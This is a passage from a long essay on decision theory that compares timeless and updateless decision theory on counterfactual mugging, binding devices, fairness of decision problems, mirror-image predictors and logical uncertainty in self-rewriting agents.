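DiGiovanni discusses several objections, mostly about the transparent boxes. One is that the earlier self can decide what the later self will do. He replies that forming an intention doesn't oblige your later self to carry it out, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

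Another objection is that time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so nobody could carry out a plan without some duty to their earlier selves. DiGiovanni answers that usually either nothing relevant changes in between or the first decision has already determined what follows. People can also influence their later selves in ordinary ways. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym will find it easier to exercise than to go home. But he doubts he could make himself feel worse about taking both transparent boxes when the money is right in front of him.

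A third objection is that the later self is choosing a policy, and one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that one-boxing makes the most money only when judged by the prior, the view of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. The later self does know, so the objection assumes that the agent should be updateless.

He also considers a question Carlsmith asks about Parfit's hitchhiker. If you would set up a bomb in the desert to blow off your arm unless you paid the driver later, why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni compares this with a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to, because you are already safe.

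A TDT agent would not accept this comparison for Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver's decision to rescue you depended on what he expected you to do, not on what he expected your mother to do. If he had rescued you only because he correctly expected her to burn the money, a TDT mother would burn it. DiGiovanni thinks that anything the later self is certain of is fixed, so he also takes both transparent boxes. A defender of TDT can agree with him that an agent should choose by its present evidence, but would hold that some of the facts it is certain of depend on its choice.

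The time-slice view shows that refusing needn't be inconsistent, but it doesn't establish that an updateless agent is making a mistake. It assumes that an agent's stages are separate decision-makers, which is part of what the two sides dispute. DiGiovanni also accepts that it might be reasonable to convince yourself beforehand that updateless choice is rational. He objects to people applying this reasoning where it doesn't fit, such as in anthropic puzzles where no earlier self existed to make a commitment.

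### When the best plan is not the best series of acts

Schwarz defends a similar view in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which responds to a puzzle by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the puzzle, you first play a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box. You then bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. You are almost certain that the prediction was correct.

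| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the prediction was correct | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet that the prediction was correct | $25 | $25 |
| Take two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The version of CDT that Schwarz favours recommends taking one box and then betting that the prediction was correct. But taking two boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would pay $50 more, whatever the predictor expected. So an agent that could choose the whole plan at once would reject the plan it carries out when it makes the two choices separately, even though it learns nothing relevant between them.

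Schwarz doesn't consider this a flaw. When you choose a box, you don't control how you will bet later, so you should treat the later bet as if another person were making it. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can each do the best they can and still end up worse off than if both had cooperated. He argues that evaluating whole plans assumes control that the agent doesn't have.

A TDT agent needs this defence in the mugging but not in Ahmed's puzzle. In Ahmed's puzzle, if the predictor is perfect, setting the output to one box means that the predictor expected one box. The four plans are then worth $125, $75, $25 and −$25, so the best plan is the one a TDT agent carries out. In the mugging, the agent would choose a plan before the toss that includes paying on tails, but unless it binds itself, it doesn't control what it will do once it has seen tails.

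### Acts and policies

The two sides might both be right if they are answering different questions. In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a "global" version of CDT that evaluates people as well as acts. On this version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is a cooperator. Applied to the mugging, it implies that refusing is the right act after tails, even though the best sort of agent to be before the toss is one that pays.

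*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also treats the two questions separately. It classifies theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and by whether they are updateless or "updateful", meaning that the agent conditions on the observation before choosing. This gives six theories, and TDT, as described here, is closest to updateful functional decision theory. So someone can accept TDT's account of which facts depend on the agent's choice without accepting that the agent should choose by the prior.

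In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski reports that Daniel Herrmann and Cole Wyeth hold views similar to MacAskill's, basing his account of Herrmann on conversations. Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* addresses the related question of when an agent sees herself as being in control. Roughly, she sees herself as controlling a set of alternatives when the probability she gives each one follows how desirable she finds it. This account doesn't by itself decide between acts and policies. But an agent certain of tails would presumably not see herself as controlling the coin, because she gives heads a probability of zero however much she would prefer it.

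*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes a related condition called austerity, under which an agent's model leaves out events it considers impossible. If an agent met this condition after seeing tails, its model would contain no worlds in which the coin landed heads, so the agent couldn't give any weight to the $10,000.

Wyeth sets out his own position in *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful*. An "action theory" concerns the best action, and a "policy theory" concerns the best policy when the environment may be able to read it. An "agent theory" concerns the best way to build a physical agent, given limits on its computing power. Wyeth classifies FDT as a policy theory and is fairly convinced that it is correct within its domain. But he thinks it outperforms CDT in very few situations unless agents are simple programs that somebody can copy exactly. He mainly cares about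 which theories will help people build and understand AI, so he supports the division without addressing MacAskill's question of which act is right.

The division explains why both answers to the mugging can seem obvious. But an agent can't be the sort that pays and also refuse to pay. Someone who accepts MacAskill's view has to say that the best sort of agent will sometimes do the wrong thing.

### Demski's argument against separating them

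Demski thinks the division misrepresents what a decision problem is. He begins *Coherent Care* with three ways of looking at decision theory: as a theory of good advice, of how to design agents, or of the agents we find in nature. A theorist who gives advice starts from a *decision-point*, which consists of the agent's beliefs, its desires and the actions available to it. If a decision-point is all there is to a problem, the agent that has seen tails only needs advice about what to do now, and the right advice is to refuse.

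He objects that the description of a decision-point can look perfectly coherent even though the agent could never be in it. His example is the smoking lesion, which works like the chewing gum problem, but with a lesion that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, which is harmless and enjoyable in this story. But an agent that knows it follows CDT already knows that it will smoke, whether or not it has the lesion. So it can't believe both that smoking is evidence of the lesion in general and that this applies to its own case.

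Demski therefore proposes a different definition. A *decision procedure* takes a decision-point and returns an action. A *decision problem* takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The world can depend on what the procedure returns at more than one decision-point, but not on the procedure's code. With this definition, we can put an agent into a problem and work out what happens, including whether the beliefs we gave it are accurate. If they are, he calls the problem *calibrated* for that agent. Calibration matters because a theory that performs badly due to false beliefs someone gave it hasn't been tested fairly.

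He offers two definitions of calibration. In *observation calibration*, the agent's beliefs have to match the true probabilities given what it observes. The mugging meets this definition because, if the agent observes tails, the true probability of tails given that observation is 1. If the coin lands heads, the predictor can still consult the procedure about what it would do on tails.

*Subjective-state calibration* requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions in a problem when an agent with those beliefs is consulted. The ordinary mugging fails this test if the predictor works by consulting the agent's decision procedure. An agent that is certain of tails is then consulted when the coin lands tails, and also when it lands heads and the predictor wants to know what the agent would do. Since the coin lands heads half the time, the agent shouldn't be certain. With corrected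 beliefs, it assigns a probability of one half to being in the predictor's imagination. Paying is then worth $4,950 even to an agent that updates, provided it cares about the money that the real agent gets.

Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, although he might come to think that the two are equally general. If one accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average performance in a problem, the updateless procedure is best and the agent should pay. Acts and policies are then not judged separately, because an act is just what the procedure returns at one decision-point.

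Rachel can reject the second condition. She can accept Demski's definition of a decision problem and agree that payers do better on average, but still deny that the average determines what she should do after tails. His argument gives her a reason to be suspicious of problems described only from the agent's point of view, but no reason to care about heads once she has correctly ruled it out.

His definition also creates a difficulty for UDT, because the problem specifies what the agent believes at each decision-point but not a prior. A UDT agent has to supply its own, and no single prior makes it do best in every problem. CDT and evidential decision theory don't need one. Demski regards this as a real disadvantage of UDT.

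His last argument is about what makes something an agent. The parts of an animal generally work together. A shark's skin helps it swim, for example, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks an agent's decisions should work together too, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. One way to make this precise is to require that no alternative would be better by the standards of every decision-point involved.

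But this requirement permits refusing. Paying is better by the agent's standards before the toss, and refusing is better by its standards after seeing tails, so neither is better by both. Demski allows that an agent might reasonably refuse because it cares only about what happens in the real world. He suggests treating the result of the coin as part of the agent's uncertainty about what to value, though he says he hasn't fully worked this out. So he argues against treating acts and policies as unrelated subjects, but he doesn't rule out every theory that tells the agent to keep the $100.

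### Binding beforehand and refusing afterwards

An agent can consistently buy a binding device before the toss and, if it has no device, refuse to pay after tails, because it makes the two choices with different evidence. Buying the device while heads is still possible affects what the predictor will expect, but handing over $100 after tails affects only the $100. An agent that bought the device will pay, but it can still think that paying is a waste of money.

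The first cost of this position is the price of the device, say $1,000. Both before the toss and after tails, the agent would rather have paid without a device than have bought one and paid.

| Course of action | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without a device | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Buy a device and pay | $3,950 | −$1,100 |
| Refuse without a device | $0 | $0 |

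So Demski's requirement permits refusing but counts against buying the device. A defender can reply, as Schwarz does, that the agent can't choose the first row before the toss, because it knows that without a device its later self will refuse. It buys the device for the same reason that two people who don't trust each other pay for an enforceable contract. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether one agent at two times should be able to do better than two such people.

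The second cost comes from muggings the agent doesn't foresee. If it foresees a fraction f of them and pays c dollars for a device each time, it averages f × ($4,950 − c) per mugging. If it foresees half of them and each device costs $1,000, it averages $1,975, compared with $4,950 for an agent that pays the mugger without a device.

Some philosophers have looked for easier ways to bind oneself. Greene discusses Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", who resolves on the best plan in advance and later sticks to it without any device to enforce it. DiGiovanni would deny that such a resolution binds the later self. Greene points out that even if it does, it can't help an agent that first hears of the prediction when it has to choose. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory avoids this problem because under it the agent should do what it *would* have bound itself to do, judged by the beliefs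 it started with. But someone who adopts Meacham's theory has given up the view that refusing is correct and accepted something close to UDT.

The third drawback is that the agent will sometimes pay to avoid free information, such as by paying a bystander not to reveal how the coin landed. On the time-slice view, this is no stranger than keeping news from another person who would act on it against your interests. But a CDT agent can give the same reply, so a defender of TDT who uses it has to give up Yudkowsky's objection that CDT agents pay for ignorance.

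All three drawbacks depend on how easily the agent can bind itself. A commenter on LessWrong complained that comparisons between theories often let one agent decide in advance to follow FDT but give the CDT agent no way to bind itself. The commenter argued that deciding to follow FDT is a way of binding oneself, so a CDT agent should have that option too. An agent that can rewrite its own code can bind itself with almost no effort. A TDT agent that thinks refusing is correct will therefore still rewrite itself before the toss, and its successor will pay on tails. The defender has to say that the original agent was right to create a successor that chooses wrongly when it pays.

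## Is counterfactual mugging a fair test?

Before the toss, a TDT agent would rather have an algorithm that pays on tails. Some problems would make any agent want a different algorithm, so whether this preference counts against TDT depends on whether counterfactual mugging is one of them.

### Problems that reward a way of thinking

The clearest example is the Alphabetical Box, in which a parent can save her daughter only by choosing between two labelled boxes alphabetically. Yudkowsky also gives a gentler version, in which the Predictor puts a million dollars in box A for anyone it expects to pick alphabetically, and leaves that box empty for everyone else. Taking box A because you calculated that it is worth the most doesn't count. CDT, TDT and UDT agents all choose by calculating expected utility, so with enough notice, all three would want to rewrite themselves.

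Yudkowsky concludes that an agent's wish to rewrite itself reveals a fault only if the problem is fair, meaning that doing poorly on it reflects badly on the agent's rationality. He adds that the agent must do worse systematically, not through one piece of bad luck, and must foresee this. Even these conditions aren't enough, because in the chewing gum problem a carrier of the gene can expect to do worse than non-carriers, but she wishes for different genes, not for a different way of making decisions.

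An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging might win $10,000 or lose $100, so luck seems to matter a great deal. A side bet removes the luck. Suppose anyone can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss, and an agent that will pay on tails bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives $10,000 from the predictor and loses the bet. If it lands tails, the agent wins the bet and pays $100. Either way, it ends up $4,950 ahead. An agent that refuses to pay can't guarantee itself any gain by betting at even odds. A TDT agent can work this out in advance, so neither bad luck nor surprise explains its poor performance. But an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed can't make the bet.

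The Alphabetical Box is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent thinks. Yudkowsky also imagines a Predictor that hates everyone who follows a certain theory, Q, and leaves box B empty for them whatever they would choose. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the Predictor puts the million in box B for anyone who will take only that box, whether that person chooses by TDT or by alphabetical order.

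### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky makes fairness more precise in terms of a problem's mechanism, the procedure that determines what each agent receives. In an *action-determined* problem, the mechanism uses no information about the agent except its past actions. In a *decision-determined* problem, the mechanism can also use choices the agent will make but hasn't made yet. In both kinds, the agent's algorithm, genes and name are irrelevant.

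Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the Predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Nozick's original version is not even decision-determined, since his Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

A record of past choices and payoffs can't show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. The length of the illness seems to depend only on the choice, but perhaps everyone who took B had a gene that made it dangerous, and people without the gene would have recovered from it in a day. The length of the illness would then depend on the gene as well as the choice.

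Yudkowsky claims that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems. For decision-determined problems, he constructs Gloria, who always makes the decision with the best lottery over outcomes. Each decision in these problems leads to the same lottery for every agent, so no agent can do better than Gloria. She doesn't need to believe that taking one box causes the million to appear, and Yudkowsky suggests that she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem from a small file. Unlike a CDT agent that makes resolutions, she needs no advance notice of the problem.

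A defender of CDT might object that it is unfair to treat people according to choices they haven't made yet. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, where a selfish driver has an ordinary reason to predict whether a stranger will pay him. He asks "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?", since other people do treat us according to what they expect us to do.

### A choice the agent never faces

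Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet Yudkowsky's restriction that the mechanism can refer only to choices the agent "does definitely face" sooner or later in the problem. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays according to what the agent would have done on tails, a choice the agent never faces. Otherwise, the problem looks decision-determined too, since everyone who would pay on tails gets the same lottery and everyone who would refuse gets nothing.

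On this wording, counterfactual mugging is not decision-determined. Yudkowsky defines Gloria only for decision-determined problems, so his definition doesn't cover what she would do in this one. A TDT agent can therefore refuse to pay without contradicting his claim that a fully informed TDT agent decides as Gloria does. If the agent wanted to rewrite itself, that would not count against TDT either. This agrees with his comment to Dai that the mugging lies outside the class of problems to which TDT corresponds.

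The restriction is sensible because it ensures that a decision-determined problem uses no more information about the agent than an action-determined one. The agent makes the same choices in both, and those choices determine the payoff. Without the restriction, a problem could reward an agent for what it would do in any imaginary situation.

But the restriction also excludes problems that Yudkowsky uses against CDT. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, so the driver abandons him because of a choice he never faces. Likewise, an agent that would also take the thousand after seeing the million never sees the million. Yudkowsky does say that Parfit's Hitchhiker is not purely decision-determined, but he gives a different reason, that some people blush more readily than others or are mistaken about their own trustworthiness. He lets Gloria answer the problem if the driver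 is an ideal predictor.

A defender of TDT could revise the restriction so that the mechanism may refer to a choice the agent misses because of its own decision, but not to one it misses by chance. Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes would then be fair, and counterfactual mugging would not.

The revision fails when the Predictor is imperfect. Suppose the Predictor in the transparent-box problem makes a mistake one time in a hundred. An agent that would leave the thousand finds an empty box 1% of the time, and in those cases chance keeps it from facing the choice that the Predictor examined. Under the revision, the problem would be fair with a perfect Predictor but unfair with one that is right 99% of the time, even though Yudkowsky explicitly allows chance in the mechanism. The revised restriction also looks designed to fit TDT, which holds the coin fixed because the coin doesn't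 depend on the agent's decision. A defender of CDT could just as easily insist that only action-determined problems are fair.

Gloria's method works without the restriction, as long as each decision leads to the same lottery for every agent that makes it. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. *Coherent Care* similarly defines a decision problem so that the outcome can depend on what an agent would do at several decision-points but not on its code. So dropping the restriction seems better than excusing TDT. The agent's wish to rewrite itself counts against the claim that TDT is reflectively consistent on fair problems, but it doesn't settle whether refusing after tails is wrong.

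A two-sided version of the mugging makes TDT's difficulty clearer. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and it pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that always refuses gains nothing, so Rachel can no longer say that refusing left her richer than Irene.

Whether a TDT agent pays here depends on how it draws the diagram. If one decision node represents its answer on both sides of the coin, setting that node to "pay" earns $9,900. If each side has its own node, an agent that has seen tails holds its answer on heads fixed, so paying only loses $100. People have disagreed even about the ordinary mugging. In a LessWrong discussion, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one commenter called TDT "underspecified" and reported that Nesov thought one could set it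 up by hand to pay, though others were sceptical. The commenter also wished for a formal account of the problems on which TDT and UDT agree.

### When new information excuses a change of mind

Yudkowsky's exception for new information also protects TDT from his charge of dynamic inconsistency. He illustrates the charge with an agent that must act at 9 o'clock and prefers one action at 7 but another at 8. If the time of the decision doesn't affect the outcome, the agent can see at 6 that one of these actions is better, and it will want an algorithm that chooses that action at both times. But an agent that learns something between 7 and 8 may have a good reason to change its mind.

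Taken literally, however, this exception would also excuse the player in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais example, who pays to move the switch before noon and pays again to move it back afterward. By then the player has new information, having learned from the die roll that the game continues. But the switch matters only if the game continues, so this information is no reason to change the setting, and the player is still inconsistent. The exception should therefore cover only information that is relevant to the choice.

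A TDT agent has a better excuse than the Allais player, because learning that the coin landed tails rules out the possibility in which being willing to pay would have earned it $10,000.

A defender can reasonably say that the agent has a reason for changing its mind. This answers the charge of dynamic inconsistency, at least as Yudkowsky uses the term, but not the charge of reflective inconsistency, because reflective inconsistency has no exception for changes made for a reason, and before the toss the agent already wanted an algorithm that pays on tails.

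### The mirror-image predictor

If a fair problem can depend on choices the agent never faces, then a problem that rewards refusing to pay can also be fair. In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, the LessWrong contributor Caspian describes a predictor called No-mega, which asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the predictor in counterfactual mugging.

In a closer mirror image of counterfactual mugging, a second predictor also tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 on tails, but on heads it pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay on tails. The agent can't tell the two predictors apart, so it needs one policy for both.

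| Policy | Expected value with the first predictor | Expected value with the second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | −$50 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $5,000 |

Let q be the probability of meeting the first predictor and q′ the probability of meeting the second.

- Pay on tails: 4,950q − 50q′
- Refuse on tails: 5,000q′

Paying is better only if 4,950q is greater than 5,050q′, so the first predictor must be more than about 1.02 times as likely as the second. If the agent is certain to meet one of them, q must be above 50.5%. The calculation is the same as for an imperfect predictor, which had to be right more than 50.5% of the time for binding to be worthwhile. In both cases, an agent that pays on tails gets the prize on heads with some probability, and an agent that refuses gets it with the remaining probability.

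If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $50 more than paying. A TDT agent already refuses, so it has no reason to rewrite itself, and a UDT agent with the same prior refuses too. If the first predictor has a 60% chance of turning up, paying is worth $2,950 and refusing is worth $2,000. The TDT agent would then spend up to $950 on a device that makes it pay. So whether the agent wants a rewrite depends on which predictors it expects to meet.

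An agent that can tell the two predictors apart can adopt a policy of paying the first and refusing the second, so the second predictor gives it no reason to refuse the first.

Recognising No-mega doesn't help in the same way, because No-mega pays according to how the agent would respond to the *ordinary* predictor. Caspian imagines a box from which No-mega emerges with probability p and the ordinary predictor emerges otherwise. The ordinary predictor tosses its coin after coming out. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. (One reply to Caspian puts the limit at 9/29, or about 31%, but it counts the payment as $1,000 instead of $100.)

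Suppose p is 40%. Before the box opens, a policy of refusing is worth $4,000 and a policy of paying is worth $2,970. A UDT agent that uses this prior will refuse even if it sees the ordinary predictor come out.

A TDT agent also refuses if it can't change its code. If it can, then once it sees the ordinary predictor come out, it will want to bind itself to pay, because the coin hasn't landed and No-mega is no longer a possibility. No-mega can foresee this and will pay it nothing. So before opening the box, the TDT agent has a reason to install a successor that will refuse even after seeing the ordinary predictor. In this case, becoming updateless leads the agent to keep its $100.

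The mere possibility of a mirror-image predictor isn't a good defence of TDT, because the same defence would excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem. One could imagine a second Predictor that fills box B only if it expects the agent to take both boxes. If the two Predictors are equally likely and the agent can't tell them apart, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. A defender of TDT in counterfactual mugging needs evidence that predictors that reward refusing are about as common as those that reward paying.

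Greene argues that the money EDT agents win in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't carry over to other problems, such as the transparent boxes. Similarly, the success of payers in the mugging, where they average $4,950, carries over only to worlds in which enough predictors reward paying.

No-mega may deserve a lower prior because its rule refers to another predictor and is therefore more complicated. This argument is weaker against the second predictor, whose rule is about as simple as the first's.

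A better reason to expect more predictors who reward paying than predictors who reward refusing is that rewarding paying can be profitable. Suppose an insurer that can predict its customers' behaviour asks for the premium only after a year without a fire. If there is a fire, it compensates only the customers it expects would have paid. A customer whose house didn't burn down gains nothing by paying, but people who dislike risk would be glad to be the kind of customer who pays, and the insurer can make money from them. An insurer that compensated only those who would refuse to pay would soon go bankrupt.

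However, no insurer would offer $10,000 against $100 on a fair coin. With its usual stakes, counterfactual mugging is a gift to people who pay, and an agent can't learn from the insurance example whether a stranger who gives money away is more likely to reward paying or refusing.

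## Can the rewrite be carried out and trusted?

Suppose counterfactual mugging is a fair test, and a TDT agent decides at noon to install an updateless successor. The examples so far specified the possible worlds, their probabilities and the payoff of every policy. An agent that rewrites its own code has to work these out itself, with limited time to calculate and an incomplete idea of what might happen. The agent also has to rely on the new code to make choices that the agent can't foresee at noon.

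### Working out what a policy is worth

An updateless agent needs to know what to expect from a policy such as "if I see X, I do Y", including in worlds where it never sees X. The obvious method, conditioning its prior on that sentence, can give the wrong answer. *The Happy Dance Problem* describes a simple case where this happens, with no predictor and no difficult mathematics.

An agent may receive a pile of money. If it does, it chooses whether to do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. The money is worth $1,000 to the agent if it doesn't dance and $900 if it does. Its prior assigns probability 0.5 to getting no money, 0.4 to getting the money and dancing, and 0.1 to getting the money and not dancing. Dancing doesn't affect whether the money arrives, so the agent shouldn't dance.

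On the plainest logical reading, "if I get the money, I dance" is false in only one case, where the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. Logicians call this reading the material conditional. Conditioning on it removes the one case that contradicts it and scales up the others:

- Dance: removing 0.1 leaves 0.9, so the probability of money is 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.444. The policy is worth 0.444 × $900 = $400.
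- Don't dance: removing 0.4 leaves 0.6, so the probability of money is 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.167. The policy is worth 0.167 × $1,000 ≈ $167.

The agent dances because it treats refusing as bad news about the money. A TDT agent wouldn't make this mistake, since it would see the money first and then compare $900 with $1,000. If it installed a successor that evaluated policies the way the dancing agent does, it would make itself worse at an easy problem.

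One repair keeps the probability of money at 0.5 and sets the probability of dancing, once the money has arrived, to one or zero. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500, which is correct. But this repair fails for the transparent boxes, where being an agent that leaves the thousand does make a full box more likely.

The agent's prior may not distinguish the two kinds of problem. Suppose a predictor that is right 80% of the time gives the money to agents it expects to dance, and the agent is equally likely to be a dancer or not. The probabilities of the three outcomes are again 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but now the agent should dance. To tell the cases apart, the agent needs probabilities for what its code would do if it saw the money, even in worlds where no money arrives.

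| | Dancing has no influence | A predictor rewards dancers |
|---|---|---|
| Money arrives, code would dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money arrives, code wouldn't dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, code would dance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, code wouldn't dance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of dancing | $450 | $720 |
| Value of not dancing | $500 | $200 |

*The Happy Dance Problem* calls these extra facts observation counterfactuals. A TDT agent already has something similar in its decision node, which can represent what its computation returns on a given input. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* adds a policy node to an ordinary causal diagram and likewise doesn't condition on what the agent observes.

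These methods work once somebody has drawn the right diagram. That is easy for an agent that has read the predictor's code and found a copy of itself inside. But if the agent meets a stranger who claims to be good at reading people, it has to guess how much the stranger's prediction depends on its policy, and there is no general method for working this out.

Accurate self-knowledge doesn't fix the first method. A reader of the dance problem objected that an updateless agent with any self-knowledge wouldn't give a probability of 0.4 to a dance it was never going to do. But suppose the agent is almost sure that it will dance, and gives a probability of only 0.001 to getting the money and not dancing. Conditioning on the material conditional makes dancing worth about $450 and not dancing worth about $2, so the agent dances, as it expected. If it had started out almost sure that it wouldn't dance,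 not dancing would have looked far better, and that expectation would have been accurate too. To pick the better of the two expectations, the agent would need to know what each leads to, and it can't work that out from its probabilities for actions and outcomes.

### A coin that the agent can calculate

Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a digit of pi far beyond any the agent has calculated, and treats odd as tails and even as heads. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth the usual $4,950. If the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd, it gives "even" a probability of zero and refuses to pay, as it would after seeing a coin land tails.

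The agent must therefore install its successor before it calculates the digit, just as it would have to before seeing a coin.

Rachel can also argue here that the $10,000 was impossible all along, because an odd digit of pi could never have been even, whereas a coin that landed tails might have landed heads. However, the agent can't know this before it calculates the digit. Over many games with different digits, agents that pay would still average about $4,950 per game if the predictor doesn't favour odd digits.

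An updateless agent can't ignore the results of all calculation, because it needs calculation to compare policies and even to see that the prediction depends on its answer. As a commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* explains, the agent should ignore enough mathematics to pay the predictor, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem and acts at random. The example in that discussion is a game that depends on whether a large number is prime.

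Suppose the predictor picks a number with 100 digits. If the number isn't prime, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, the predictor pays $10,000 to agents that would have paid the $100. How much a policy of paying is worth depends on how much the agent has worked out.

| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
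| How common primes of this size are | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number | 1 in 61 | $65 |
| That the number isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

The best policy changes with every step, and nothing in the mathematics marks one of these steps as the place to stop.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) offers a partial solution. It uses a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The probabilities work like prices in a market where simple programs bet on which statements are true. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and feeds the later beliefs into the policy, which returns an action.

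In the digit game, the agent's early beliefs give odd and even equal weight, so it chooses a policy of paying regardless of its later beliefs. If someone instead offers a simple bet on the digit, the best policy is to calculate the digit and bet accordingly. The agent can do the calculation in both games, because its policy determines how it uses the result.

The same method helps in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to run the Predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in box B before choosing. If the agent treats the contents as settled, it takes both boxes, and a Predictor that can foresee this leaves box B empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early enough for the Predictor to follow that part of its reasoning, it does better with a policy of taking only box B, which gets it the million.

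However, somebody has to decide how long the early stage lasts. A longer stage leads to more sensible policies because the agent's beliefs are less wild when it commits, but it also gives the agent more time to work out the digit first, especially if the digit is easy to calculate. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop.

In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much but make it rely more on beliefs it formed too soon. He thinks no general solution exists, because to know which information to ignore, an agent must either have thought about it already or have been lucky in its prior. His argument against a perfect rule seems right, though a rough rule might still work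 well in the problems an agent is likely to meet.

The agent also has to recognise that a digit is hard to calculate. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* described an agent that considers only short proofs, in a game where finding the value of the "coin" takes a long one. This agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. To work that out, it would have to prove that the value has no shorter proof, which it can't do. Another participant replied that the agent could learn from experience that such calculations are usually hard, and that a probability would be enough.

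Another suggestion in that discussion was to locate the uncertainty in the predictor's choice of question. Suppose the predictor says it would have paid if the second prime number were 4. The agent knows that the second prime is 3 and shouldn't pretend otherwise. But if the predictor tossed a coin to choose between a true statement and a false one, this is an ordinary counterfactual mugging, and the agent can pay without forgetting any mathematics. If the predictor deliberately looked for a false statement, paying only loses money. The agent still has to set aside its knowledge of which statement the predictor chose, and the participants didn't settle how early a state of knowledge it should go back to.

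TDT's successor has a default answer that a designer of UDT lacks, because it keeps whatever the agent had calculated by noon. That answer depends on how far the agent happened to have got. The successor will pay in the prime-number game if the agent has ruled out divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 by then, but will refuse if the agent has only worked out how common primes are.

Early policy selection also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. Like many learning agents, it sometimes picks an option at random to find out what happens. If the agent crosses during one of these experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

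Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, the troll would destroy the bridge, and crossing would lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it knows that if it can prove that crossing leads to 0, then crossing leads to 0. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0, and it doesn't cross except as an experiment. Shortening the early stage only delays this, as long as that stage still grows with the agent's total time to calculate. Demski presents the argument as a sketch, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

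### When the noon beliefs are bad

The successor judges policies by the probabilities the agent held at noon, but it can still learn, as the urn example showed. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport illustrate this in *Understanding Trust* with a mugging that uses a biased coin. The agent considers every degree of bias equally likely, and the predictor shows it some practice tosses before the one that counts.

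Whether the agent should pay depends on what the predictor considers when the coin lands heads. Suppose it considers what the agent would have done on tails after the *same* practice tosses. With the usual stakes, the best policy is then to pay unless the practice tosses put the chance of tails above 100/101. Even if every practice toss lands tails, it takes 100 of them to exceed that threshold.

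Now suppose the predictor pays the $10,000 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay even after a thousand tails, because being willing to do so raises the expected prize by far more than it costs. An updateless agent therefore learns from the tosses when the predictor also takes them into account.

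But if the noon prior is bad enough, the agent will also choose a bad policy for learning. A logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to make them coherent. This is a problem for a TDT agent that rewrites itself as soon as it is switched on, because it binds its successor to beliefs it has barely examined.

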